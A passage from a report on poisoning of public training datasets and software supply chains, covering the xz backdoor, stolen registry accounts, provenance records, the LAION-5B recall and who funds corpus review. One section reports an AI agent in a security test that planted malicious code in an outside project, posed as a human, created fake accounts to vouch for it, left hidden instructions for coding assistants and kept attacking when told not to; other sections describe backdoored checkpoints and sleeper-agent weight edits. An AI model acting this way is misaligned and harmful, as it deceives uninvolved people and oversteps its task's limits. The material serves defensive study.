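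Requiring two approvals would have made the attack harder but might not have stopped it. On 28 February 2024, a change with a subtle typo disabled a security feature in xz, and the project's records list Collin as the committer. Tan may have forged the name, but *Timeline of the xz open source attack* considers it more likely that Collin overlooked the error. A second approval adds little protection when it comes from a tired volunteer who trusts the colleague whose work he is approving. After the attack, a long-time contributor became the project's second main maintainer, which probably helps more than a formal rule would have.

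At a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), government officials discussing the case observed that users of commercial software must trust the company that sells it, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivered it. Dataset users are in much the same position as open-source users. Small teams of volunteers or academics maintain many datasets, and their funding may end while thousands of people still download their work. Someone who has cleaned files and answered questions for two years would be an obvious choice for upload rights.

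### Two earlier warnings

xz appeared to some observers to be the first serious attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. But in 2018 a smaller attack had followed much the same course. event-stream was a JavaScript package that programmers downloaded about two million times a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and gave control to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer made it depend on another package, which later received code for stealing bitcoin from the users of one wallet app. The code stayed there for more than a month, until a programmer looked into an unexpected warning message.

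A dataset can change owners just as quietly, and users who always download the latest version may not notice the new publisher. Users can protect themselves by recording which version they used and reading the list of changes before updating. The sharing site could help by announcing changes of ownership.

In the other early case, the reviewers were honest. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel under false names to see whether its maintainers would notice. None ended up in the kernel. When the experiment became widely known in April 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university. Volunteers then re-examined 435 earlier changes from the university. Most were fine, but 39 needed fixing, apparently because of ordinary mistakes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

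When a project stops trusting a contributor, someone has to check everything that person contributed, so curators need a record of who contributed what. Checking a few hundred patches took volunteers weeks, and a prolific contributor to a public dataset may have written thousands of examples. Curators also need to know whether their reviewers would catch deliberate deception. A project can test this without repeating the Minnesota researchers' mistake if its organisers agree beforehand, the reviewers know that tests sometimes happen, and somebody removes the planted items before publication.

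### Stolen accounts in 2025 and 2026

The xz attacker spent well over a year earning permission to publish. Most of the recent attacks on package registries, the sites where programmers download ready-made code, have been much quicker because the attackers stole publishing access. The two largest registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python.

In September 2025, a phishing email tricked an npm maintainer into giving up the login for several small packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. Malicious versions were online for only a few hours. Later that month, a worm (a program that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It stole publishing credentials from the computers it infected and used them to publish infected versions of more packages.

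In 2026, variants of the worm reached software that AI developers use. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, a report by the security company NSFOCUS, attackers released the worm as a toolkit in May, and a variant called Miasma appeared soon afterwards. On 1 June, Miasma poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked the project's automatic publishing system, so the malicious packages carried valid signed records of how they had been built.

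Miasma then struck a Microsoft project called durabletask. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that the attackers had first used a stolen token to upload a malicious package straight to PyPI, which bypassed the project's repository and all its checks. On 5 June they used the same contributor's account to add files to the repository. These files ran code when a programmer opened the project in certain editors or AI coding tools. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. The account evidently still worked after the first attack, so a project that removes a poisoned package must also cancel every credential that could have leaked with it.

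In November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. According to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026), these versions stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's automation system. None of these attackers is known to have tampered with training data. But people who maintain datasets use the same tools, often on the computers from which they upload new versions. An attacker who stole a curator's access token could replace part of a dataset without having to write web pages or deceive reviewers.

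### An AI agent with fake supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project, using some of the methods that had worked on xz. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

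In the most serious run, the instructions wrongly listed the intended solution as off limits. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and decided to plant malicious code in a repository there owned by developers uninvolved in the test, expecting the machine to download it.

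The model submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human. An outside developer ran some of the model's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, the model created another account and used it to vouch for the change by email and on GitHub. A maintainer refused to accept the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

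The model's actions were aimed at completing its test, not poisoning a training set, but for reviewers the aim matters less than how quickly this kind of deception can now be carried out. Jia Tan's false supporters pressed Collin by email for two months, while all of the agents' unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Reviewers should therefore give no weight to the number of accounts that support a contribution, unless they have a separate reason to believe that different people own them. The same applies to a volunteer dataset that accepts a recording or an answer after two votes.

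Follow-up experiments suggest that reasoning with such an agent would achieve little. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked directly, the model then usually said that the attack would harm someone. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it attacked in every replay. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays when the notes also included an instruction not to.

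Anthropic's own replays gave a similar result. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed it was dealing with real developers. A maintainer who suspects an agent is behind a contribution should block and report its accounts, and not expect an explanation to change its behaviour.

How common such agents will be is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described its tools' results as invented, so it may behave differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models, which attacked much less, more often suspected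 they were being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion.

These figures describe agents that turned to deception without being asked. An attacker could instruct an agent to deceive a project and let it work patiently for months, but nobody has published a test of that. The July agent was easier to recognise than Jia Tan because it was impatient and used new accounts.

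The agent also left hidden instructions for the AI coding assistants that maintainers use. If a project lets such an assistant approve changes by itself, an attacker can try to get a change approved by writing text that misleads the assistant. Curators who use a language model to judge documents face the same problem. They can reduce it by letting the model reject or flag documents but never override another check.

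### Which defences carry over to datasets

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) matches possible defences to the stages of the xz attack. The table below compares how four common defences work against both kinds of attacker and gives the closest equivalent of each for a dataset.

| Defence | Against a trusted insider like Tan | Against a stolen account | Equivalent for a dataset |
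|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve each release | Helps if the second person checks the release itself | Helps unless the thief has both accounts | A second curator approves each version and each change to the filters |
| Protected publishing accounts | No help | Helps in most cases | The same |
| Reproducible builds | Help only if they start from the reviewed source | Expose a package that doesn't match its source | Others repeat the cleaning and compare the results |
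| Delayed adoption | Would have needed more than 33 days | Usually helps, since people often find these attacks within days | Waiting before using new contributions or versions |

A second curator can approve each change to the rules that decide which web pages enter a corpus. Two people can't read billions of pages, but the rules are short, and a small change to a blocklist or filter can admit thousands of documents. Before publication, the same curator can check how many documents each source gained or lost since the last version, where a sudden jump from one site would stand out. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a stricter system for software, in which several parties review each component and a program monitors contributors' behaviour, but few volunteer projects could staff it.

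The account protections used for open-source software apply almost unchanged to datasets, because curators publish datasets from ordinary accounts. Curators can require a physical security key at login, limit who may upload, and use publishing tokens that expire quickly. The Red Hat case shows the limits of these measures, since the attackers took over the system that issued the credentials. Signing a dataset doesn't protect it either if the attacker can also use the signing key.

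A build turns the source code that programmers write into the file that a computer runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file, so a matching hash shows that nobody added anything during the build. Testers would still have missed the xz backdoor if they had started from Tan's release, because they would have rebuilt the backdoor too. They would have had to start from the public repository or compare the release with it. On the day Freund raised the alarm, the distributor Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository.

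For a corpus made from a web crawl, the equivalent is to rerun the cleaning programs on the same crawl files. Common Crawl keeps its archives, so other people can do this if the curator publishes the programs, their settings and the exact versions of the packages they depend on. If the results match, nobody added documents between the crawl and the finished corpus. Some steps will never match exactly, because a language model that rewrites pages may produce different wording each time, and a classifier can give slightly different scores on different hardware. An index dataset is even harder to reproduce, because the pictures at its addresses keep changing.

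Repeating the whole process is expensive, but a random sample can be informative for the steps that handle each page separately. Suppose a corpus consists of many equal files, and an intruder has altered k of them. If an outsider rebuilds a randomly chosen fraction f of the files, the chance of catching at least one alteration is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 250 files were altered, checking 1% of the corpus would reveal the tampering about 92% of the time. The chance falls to 1% if only one file was altered, so the curators of a widely used corpus should have someone repeat the entire process at least once. Even a perfect match would not reveal planted pages that were already in the crawl.

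Delayed adoption means waiting some days before installing a new version. It works well against attacks through stolen accounts, because security companies examine new packages as soon as they appear and registries then remove the bad ones. A week's delay would not have helped with xz. Delay also postpones fixes for known security holes, so most advice makes an exception for those fixes.

Waiting is less useful for data than for software. A poisoned package may crash, slow a computer down or contact an unfamiliar server, and any of these can alert someone who was not looking for an attack. A poisoned document has no effect until a model is trained on it, and even then it may have no visible effect until a prompt contains the trigger. Outsiders took more than a year after LAION-5B's release to report the illegal images in it, which are far easier to recognise than poison. Waiting helps most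 when people are correcting the material in the meantime, as they do on Wikipedia.

A backdoor is also easier to remove from software than from trained models. Debian replaced the malicious xz on the day Freund reported it, and installing the update removed the backdoor, though it couldn't undo harm already done, such as the theft of a password. A curator can delete a poisoned document just as fast, but every model trained on the earlier version keeps whatever it learned, and so do the copies of that model on other people's computers. The curator may not know who trained on the dataset. Prevention therefore deserves a larger share of the effort for datasets than for software.

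### Screening code corpora

Curators of code corpora can at least scan for known malware. An antivirus scan of the data collected for StarCoder2, a family of open code models, led to the removal of 59,442 of 654 million files, or about 0.009%. The scan was worth doing because it stops people from downloading working malware with their training data and keeps models from copying it.

Antivirus programs mainly recognise malware that has already been identified, so they would miss most code that contains a security hole, an ordinary-looking bug or the address of a new scam site. In the tests described earlier, StarCoder2's other filters accepted almost all of Poison Fountain's faulty code. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, the malicious parts of xz were also hard for conventional scanners to detect, because they only came together while the software was being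 built.

Curators can also check a corpus against public lists of malicious package versions, remove every listed repository and version, and repeat the check before each release. However, registries and repositories do not always contain the same code. The file that activated the xz backdoor was never in the repository, so a corpus collected from GitHub would not have contained it. Some of the 2026 attacks also bypassed the repository. Malicious releases are therefore a greater danger to the computers that build datasets than to the models that learn from public repositories.

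Curators could check code more often by running it, which isn't possible with prose. They can run each program in a sample against its own tests in an isolated environment and see which programs fail or contact unexpected addresses. This is realistic for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand coding problems, where each poisoned example also has more influence. It isn't practical for a whole corpus, since most files are fragments that need other files to work.

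### Sharing platforms and poisoned checkpoints

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, scans uploaded files with antivirus software. It also checks for pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone opens it. In April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans the site's models, reported unsafe or suspicious files in about 51,700 models. Many of these were probably harmless, because a scanner can flag a risky format without finding an attack.

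Safer formats remove much of this danger. A model file in the safetensors format contains only numbers and descriptions of them. Datasets on the site could once include a small program that users ran on their own computers to load the data. Hugging Face's datasets library dropped support for these programs in 2025.

None of this detects a poisoned dataset, because the harmful part is text that a model learns from. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) draws the same distinction for models. A model file may contain malicious code, which a scanner can look for, or the model itself may have a backdoor, which is much harder to detect.

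Coding agents combine the two dangers because they can run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's security research and AI testing teams, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, which other developers often download and train further. So a dataset that contains no program and passes every malware scan can still lead to malicious code running on a user's machine.

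In the experiments described earlier, the fine-tuned agent that leaked passwords needed at least 750 poisoned examples. One stranger would struggle to add that many to a well-reviewed dataset unnoticed, but someone who publishes the whole dataset could do it easily. Developers should therefore find out who published a fine-tuning set, use a fixed version of it, and test the resulting agent in an isolated environment before giving it real credentials. They still need to check the agent's commands before they run, because a short test is unlikely to include the trigger.

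Someone can also tamper with a checkpoint without using any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, can give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. It also reports that advanced AI agents can spot the altered values. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

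That detection method would probably miss a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because training changes values throughout a model and no small group of them stands out. A simpler way to detect an edited checkpoint is to compare its hash with the original developer's, if the developer published one.

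## Can records of origin trace and remove poisoned contributions?

Records of origin can let a curator trace one poisoned item to everything else the same account contributed. Few public datasets keep records detailed enough for this. Deleting the items does not change models already trained on them, although a developer can more easily train a planted behaviour out of a model after learning what it is.

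### What a useful record contains

A recall needs a provenance record for every item in the corpus, not just one for the whole dataset. The table shows an invented record for one answer in a question-and-answer dataset written by volunteers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | 48213 |
| Source | German section of the project's website |
| Contributor | Account 7731 |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:12 UTC |
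| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| Version | Second revision of the answer, in releases 3.1 and 3.2 of the dataset |
| Transformations | Cleaning program 2.4 removed the formatting; a translation program made item 90417 from it |

Suppose the owner of account 7731 reports that someone stole the password on 10 March. The curator searches for everything the account has contributed since that date and finds 312 answers. The transformation entries lead to another 40 English translations, which a search by account would have missed because a program produced them. The version entries show that two releases need replacing. The account's older answers can stay, because the thief didn't write them.

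In *OriginBlame*, Xue (2026) tested this kind of search on Chinese Wikipedia. Common data-processing tools discard contributors' names when they turn text into tokens, so Xue wrote a program that links each training record to its source page and that page's editors. In a set of 10,000 pages, one editor had worked on 99. A curator who knew only that this editor's text was somewhere in the dataset would have to discard all 10,000 pages instead of just those 99. Keeping the records slowed data processing by 1% to 19%.

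A list of editors for each page is still too coarse for some accounts. One bot had edited 7,953 of the 10,000 pages, so using the list to remove its contributions would delete most of the dataset, including other people's work. It is better to record who wrote each line, as version control tools already do for code. In a test on 1,000 files from the Linux kernel, Xue found that deleting every file one programmer had worked on would remove nine times as many lines as that programmer had written.

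Xue's program has to run while the curator builds the dataset. It can't add records to a dataset that already exists.

### The available schemes

Several existing schemes record part of this information, but none reliably covers the whole route from a contributor to a training set.

| Scheme | What it describes | Contributor's account | Later processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia revision history | Every edit to an article | Yes | No |
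| Software Heritage identifier | A piece of source code | Not in the identifier itself | No |
| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset, file or single record | Optional | Optional |
| SPDX or CycloneDX bill of materials | The components of a product | Not normally | Partly |
| in-toto and SLSA attestations | A step in making a file | Only whoever ran the step | Yes |
| C2PA content credentials | A picture, video or recording | Optional | Yes, if the editing program supports it |

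Wikipedia comes closest to the hypothetical record, since it keeps the account, time and text of nearly every edit. But this history doesn't cover what happens to the text after export. If a developer's cleaning program drops the revision number, the developer can match a training document to the right version of an article only by comparing the text.

Software Heritage is a nonprofit archive of public source code. It holds more than 50 billion items from over 5,000 platforms, according to its director's paper *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026). Each item has an identifier calculated from its content, in a format that became an international standard in April 2025 (Software Heritage, *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard*, 2026). A curator who finds one malicious file can use its identifier to find every exact copy in any repository. A copy with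 a single extra space has a different identifier, so the curator also needs to search for similar text. The archive keeps each project's development history, which usually lists an author, but Di Cosmo warns that it can be hard to tell who really owns a file.

Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most widely used scheme for whole datasets. Version 1.1, announced in February 2026, can link each file or record to its sources, the steps that processed it and the people or programs responsible. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions and that Common Crawl has adopted the new version.

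That number is a poor guide to how many datasets have useful records of origin. Sites such as Hugging Face generate the descriptions automatically, but *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can infer only structural details from the files, so someone has to supply the rest. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring a fuller Croissant description with every dataset submission. This should help with new research datasets but not with the hundreds of thousands already online.

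A bill of materials lists the components of a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most common formats for software, can now describe datasets too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends that a bill of materials for an AI system include each dataset's hash, licence and provenance. The recommendation is voluntary, and the provenance entry covers the sources and organisations behind a dataset but not individual accounts.

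In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) say the use of these lists for AI is still at an early stage. There is no settled way to describe how someone cleaned or filtered a dataset, and many of the largest commercial developers treat their data sources as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson recommend explicitly recording what is unknown, which would show an investigator where the records are incomplete, though it wouldn't trace any poison.

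Attestations are signed statements about how someone made a file. The in-toto attestation format can list who carried out a step, what went in and what came out. SLSA is a set of security levels for the systems that build software and issue attestations. Dataset curators could use both to document their cleaning steps, but so far they are mainly tools for software. An attestation is also only as reliable as the system that signs it, which is why the infected Red Hat packages of June 2026 had valid attestations.

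C2PA content credentials are signed histories that cameras and editing programs attach to pictures, video and sound. Many websites remove these credentials when they process an upload, so a missing credential isn't evidence of tampering. A curator who insisted on credentials would therefore lose most of the pictures on the web. Even a valid credential covers only the picture, not the caption that a dataset pairs with it.

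### How well public datasets document their sources

Most public datasets have poor records of even basic facts, such as their licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections and found that GitHub and Hugging Face gave no licence for more than 70% of them. The audit reduced this to 30% by tracing the datasets to their creators. Of the Hugging Face licences it checked, 66% were in a different category from the creator's licence, often a more permissive one.

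Publishers have a legal reason to get a dataset's licence right, so those who get it wrong probably haven't kept careful records of their contributors either. The licence itself doesn't help anyone find poisoned data.

More recent audits found little improvement. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets whose labels allowed free reuse. Only 2.3% included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications they studied. Of the models trained on datasets that included both, only about 28% kept the copyright notice, which may be the clearest record of who made the data.

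The same audit suggests that it would be hard to find the models affected by a recall. The researchers collected about 152,000 Hugging Face models, including those with at least one "like" and the models they were derived from. They could identify a training dataset for only 26%, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors. For the rest, a user could not determine from the metadata whether a recalled dataset had gone into the model.

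Arda and colleagues found that the papers accompanying 602 datasets covered an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 90% discussed the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter reported when its creators had collected the data. A curator would need those dates to limit a recall to the period after an account was stolen. The figures are approximate, because the study used a language model to assess 500 of the papers and nobody checked the output.

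Automation helps mainly with facts that a computer can observe. All 554,300 Hugging Face datasets sampled in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) had a creation date, which the site records automatically, but only 10.2% listed a language. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a similar pattern in automatically generated bills of materials for Hugging Face models. All the required fields were present, but much of the AI-specific information was thin or missing.

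### A recall step by step

LAION-5B is the best precedent for recalling a large public dataset. It was recalled because it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, but a curator who discovered poisoned data would have to take much the same steps.

A recall begins when someone reports a problem to the curators. LAION learned of the Stanford Internet Observatory's findings from Bloomberg only one day before the Observatory published them, and complained that the researchers had known about the links for weeks or months. A private warning would be even more important with a backdoor, because anyone could use the trigger once it was public. Curators can make private warnings easier by publishing a security contact.

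LAION withdrew the dataset and every derived version it could reach on 19 December 2023, the day the report came out. It had to take everything down because it didn't yet have the information to find all the illegal links. With good records, a curator could withdraw one account's contributions within hours and leave the rest online.

The search took months. Between February and April 2024, child-protection groups gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known images and web addresses. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched these or Stanford's hashes. As a precaution, it also removed any pair that had both a very high score from an automatic filter and suspicious words in its text. In total it removed about 65 million pairs, or roughly 29,000 for every match.

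Without such a list, a curator would have to start from the item reported as poisoned and look for others from the same account, website or time, then for similar text elsewhere.

The cleaned version came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. Anyone who had made a smaller dataset from the old list could compare that list with the new one and delete whatever LAION had removed. Since most of the removed links were harmless, the comparison didn't reveal which ones led to illegal images.

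Telling users about a recall is harder when the curator doesn't know who they are. LAION posted a notice on its website urging people to delete or clean their copies, which only helped those who saw it. People who want the new version have to state their affiliation first, so LAION should find it easier to contact them if there is another recall.

Derived datasets make the problem worse. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) followed the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test for AI models, through a series of fine-tuning datasets. One dataset, DeepScaleR, contained 79% of them. Another, which drew on DeepScaleR, contained 97% and became a source for a third. No one was trying to poison these datasets, but poisoned examples could have spread the same way. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that later datasets reused a good deal of earlier material without attribution. The curator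 of the original dataset may therefore have to search other public datasets for the recalled text, because their documentation won't list every copy.

Curators and developers can prepare for a recall. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for dataset documentation, asks whether the publisher has described how to remove a record and how to retire a dataset. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record which version of each dataset went into each model. Without this information, a developer who hears about a recall may not know whether it affects their models.

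### Copies and trained models

A curator can't delete other people's copies or order anyone to retrain a model. Stanford's report recommended that developers withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time the cleaned dataset came out. People who had already downloaded the model could still use it.

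A developer who learns that a model trained on poisoned documents should first test whether the poison had any effect. The developer can often identify the trigger and the intended behaviour from the documents. If the backdoor works, the developer can try training the model against that exact behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did. Retraining from a version saved before the poison entered makes sense mainly when the behaviour is dangerous and persists, or when nobody can work out what the poison was for.

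Approximate unlearning is another option, but a precise list of what to forget doesn't guarantee that the model forgets it. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about Wikipedia pages, then tried to remove the contributions of three editors. The more effective of two methods did less damage with exact records, which raised perplexity on the text the model was supposed to keep from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0, than with random lists of the same length, which raised it to about 7.5. But when given parts of the answers it was supposed to forget, the model still completed 50% to 88% of them, depending on the editor, compared with 76% before unlearning.

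These results come from single runs, and Wikipedia is a hard case because other editors often write about the same facts. A trigger that appears only in the poisoned documents might be easier to remove, but Xue didn't test one.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

The first sign of poisoning may be a strange answer from a finished model. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for passages that match its answer word for word. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

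The program can look up a phrase in the training data much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, because the developers have already sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it. It finds the longest match starting at each point in the answer and keeps the most distinctive matches, which are long or contain rare words. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages and displays up to ten documents for each.

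If a coding assistant recommended a scam address, its developer could use a tool like this to find training documents containing the address. Provenance records could then identify the account that posted them and everything else that account had contributed. In the case of the ChatGPT user who lost $2,500, such a search could have shown whether the fraudulent address was in the training data. But only OpenAI could have run it, because the tool needs the complete training data.

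Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The tool would also miss many kinds of poison. It can't trace a backdoor that produces random gibberish, because there is no matching text to find, and a model can learn to prefer one company from many documents without quoting any of them. Code is difficult too, because renaming variables breaks up the matching passages. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets of altered code, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source first.

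*DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model to name the dataset behind an answer when a user turns on a special mode. This could work without matching text, but the developer has to plan for it before training. The method also identifies only a dataset, so a curator would still need item-level records to find the contributor.

### Contributors' identity and privacy

A curator can remove all of an account's contributions without knowing the owner's real name, as long as each item is recorded under a stable pseudonym. This matters because some volunteers write about subjects that could get them into trouble with an employer or a government, and would stop if they had to show identification. Losing these volunteers would hurt data collection most in small languages.

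Detailed records also create a privacy risk because they can help someone find everything a particular person has written. Xue's program stores names and email addresses by default. Xue suggests that curators working with sensitive data delete these, keep only a hash calculated from them, and store the key to people's identities separately in encrypted form. But anyone who already knows a person's name and email address can calculate the same hash and search for it, so a random number for each account would be safer.

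If contributors can use pseudonyms, one person can run twenty sham accounts, and recalling the contributions of one leaves those of the other nineteen in place. Identity checks would make this harder, but people can buy or borrow identities, and an organised group can supply real ones. A reasonable compromise is to check the identity of the few people who can publish releases or approve other people's work, and to let everyone else use a pseudonym, with limits on how much a new account can add.

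Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show that a contributor meant well. For most of Jia Tan's time on xz, the project's history showed a helpful volunteer. After the attack, other programmers could use that history to find which changes to re-examine, but nothing in it had given them a reason to look earlier.

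## Who should secure a corpus that everyone uses?

Developers who train on public data should pay for most of its protection, because they gain the most from it and only they can test the finished model. Curators still have to do some of the work, because their corrections reach everyone who later downloads the corpus. The law supports this division only weakly. The EU's explicit rule on data poisoning doesn't apply until December 2027, and it covers certain uses of AI, not public corpora.

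### Who does the work and who pays

Volunteers do most of the reviewing on Wikipedia and decide which edits stay, while the Wikimedia Foundation's staff run the servers and build tools. The foundation's *Form 990*, a US tax filing, lists 394 employees in 2024 and an estimated 265,188 volunteers, or about 670 for each employee.

AI companies contribute some money. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before. That was 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and the service had 13 customers at the end of the year. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers, but MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* notes that the Foundation gave no financial details.

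These customers pay for access, not for review. Wikimedia Enterprise presents the fees as a way to stop donors from subsidising companies' heavy use of its servers. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports a 50% rise in bandwidth since January 2024, and Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales complained about the cost of "millions of requests" in Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

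The Foundation has money, though. The Signpost reported record revenue for 2024–25, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes readers asking why an organisation with a reported $328 million in assets needs their donations. So lack of money probably isn't why Wikipedia's snapshots have no announced waiting period. A likelier reason is that the Foundation loses little when somebody else's model learns a vandalised sentence.

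Common Crawl has only about 18 staff, or one for every 120 million pages in its August 2026 archive. Yet the Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. The foundation concluded that generative AI in its current form would probably not exist without Common Crawl.

The family foundation of Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, still provides most of Common Crawl's money, and Amazon hosts the archive through a sponsorship programme. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, said that running it costs "millions of dollars" in an interview quoted by PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. In his blog post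 *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Skrenta called such donations a small fraction of what the organisation needs and said that donors have no control over what it collects or removes.

### Why nobody pays for enough review

A clean public corpus benefits every developer, including those who paid nothing for it. Suppose good review would cost $2 million a year and save each of ten developers $500,000 in expected losses. Together they would save $5 million, so the work is worth doing. But a developer who paid for it alone would lose $1.5 million. In general, if n developers each gain b from work that costs c, the work is worthwhile for the group when nb > c, but no developer has a reason to fund it alone unless b > c.

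Developers therefore tend to filter their own copies, which protects only their own models and repeats much of the same work. Separate filtering does have one advantage, since poison that passes one company's filter may be caught by another's. But developers also have too little reason to filter well, because some of the harm falls on other people, such as the programmer who lost $2,500 after running ChatGPT's script.

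In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) propose charging AI companies a levy for heavy use of Wikipedia and similar projects. They argue that donations are too unreliable for something so many people depend on. Their example is OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic. It was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed security hole in 2014, and the emergency funding that followed was brief.

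They also worry that a project could come to depend on the companies it charges, which could then influence it by threatening to leave. They suggest capping the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company or industry provides, and reserving some of the income for language editions with few resources. The reserved money would be especially useful against poisoning, since those editions have the fewest people to catch bad edits.

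The levy would be hard to collect. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text, and the monthly exports are free, so a company that doesn't want to pay can download those instead. Wikimedia can charge for faster, more convenient access, but a true levy would need either a law or companies willing to pay for text they can get for free.

### Dividing the duties

| Party | What it is best placed to do | Main limit |
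|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Secure their accounts; declare bots and paid edits | Attackers ignore the rules |
| Curators | Correct the corpus for all future users | Small budgets; no control over old copies |
| Hosting platforms | Spot linked accounts and suspend them | Can't tell what a text will do to a model |
| Developers | Filter the final mix, test the model, limit what it can do | May not know where the data came from |
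| Governments | Set binding rules, fund research, share intelligence | Slow, and could end up policing what people write |

Contributors who poison the corpus are the most clearly at fault, but rules for contributors mostly bind honest people. Attackers hide their identities, and people who poison data as a protest openly refuse to follow such rules.

Some contributors, however, are easy to identify and have plenty of money. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on an investigation published that October into AI agents that OpenAI operated. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but these agents were neither disclosed nor approved. They attempted edits that never went live, including some meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no sign that they had coordinated through its sites or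 stolen information from it.

Nothing in Greig's account suggests that the agents were trying to poison a training set. But the Foundation had to investigate at its own expense, and it complained that the burden of such incidents was falling on smaller organisations. It wants site owners to be able to identify agents easily. It is reasonable to require any company that runs agents to make this possible, and a regulator could enforce that rule, unlike one for anonymous strangers.

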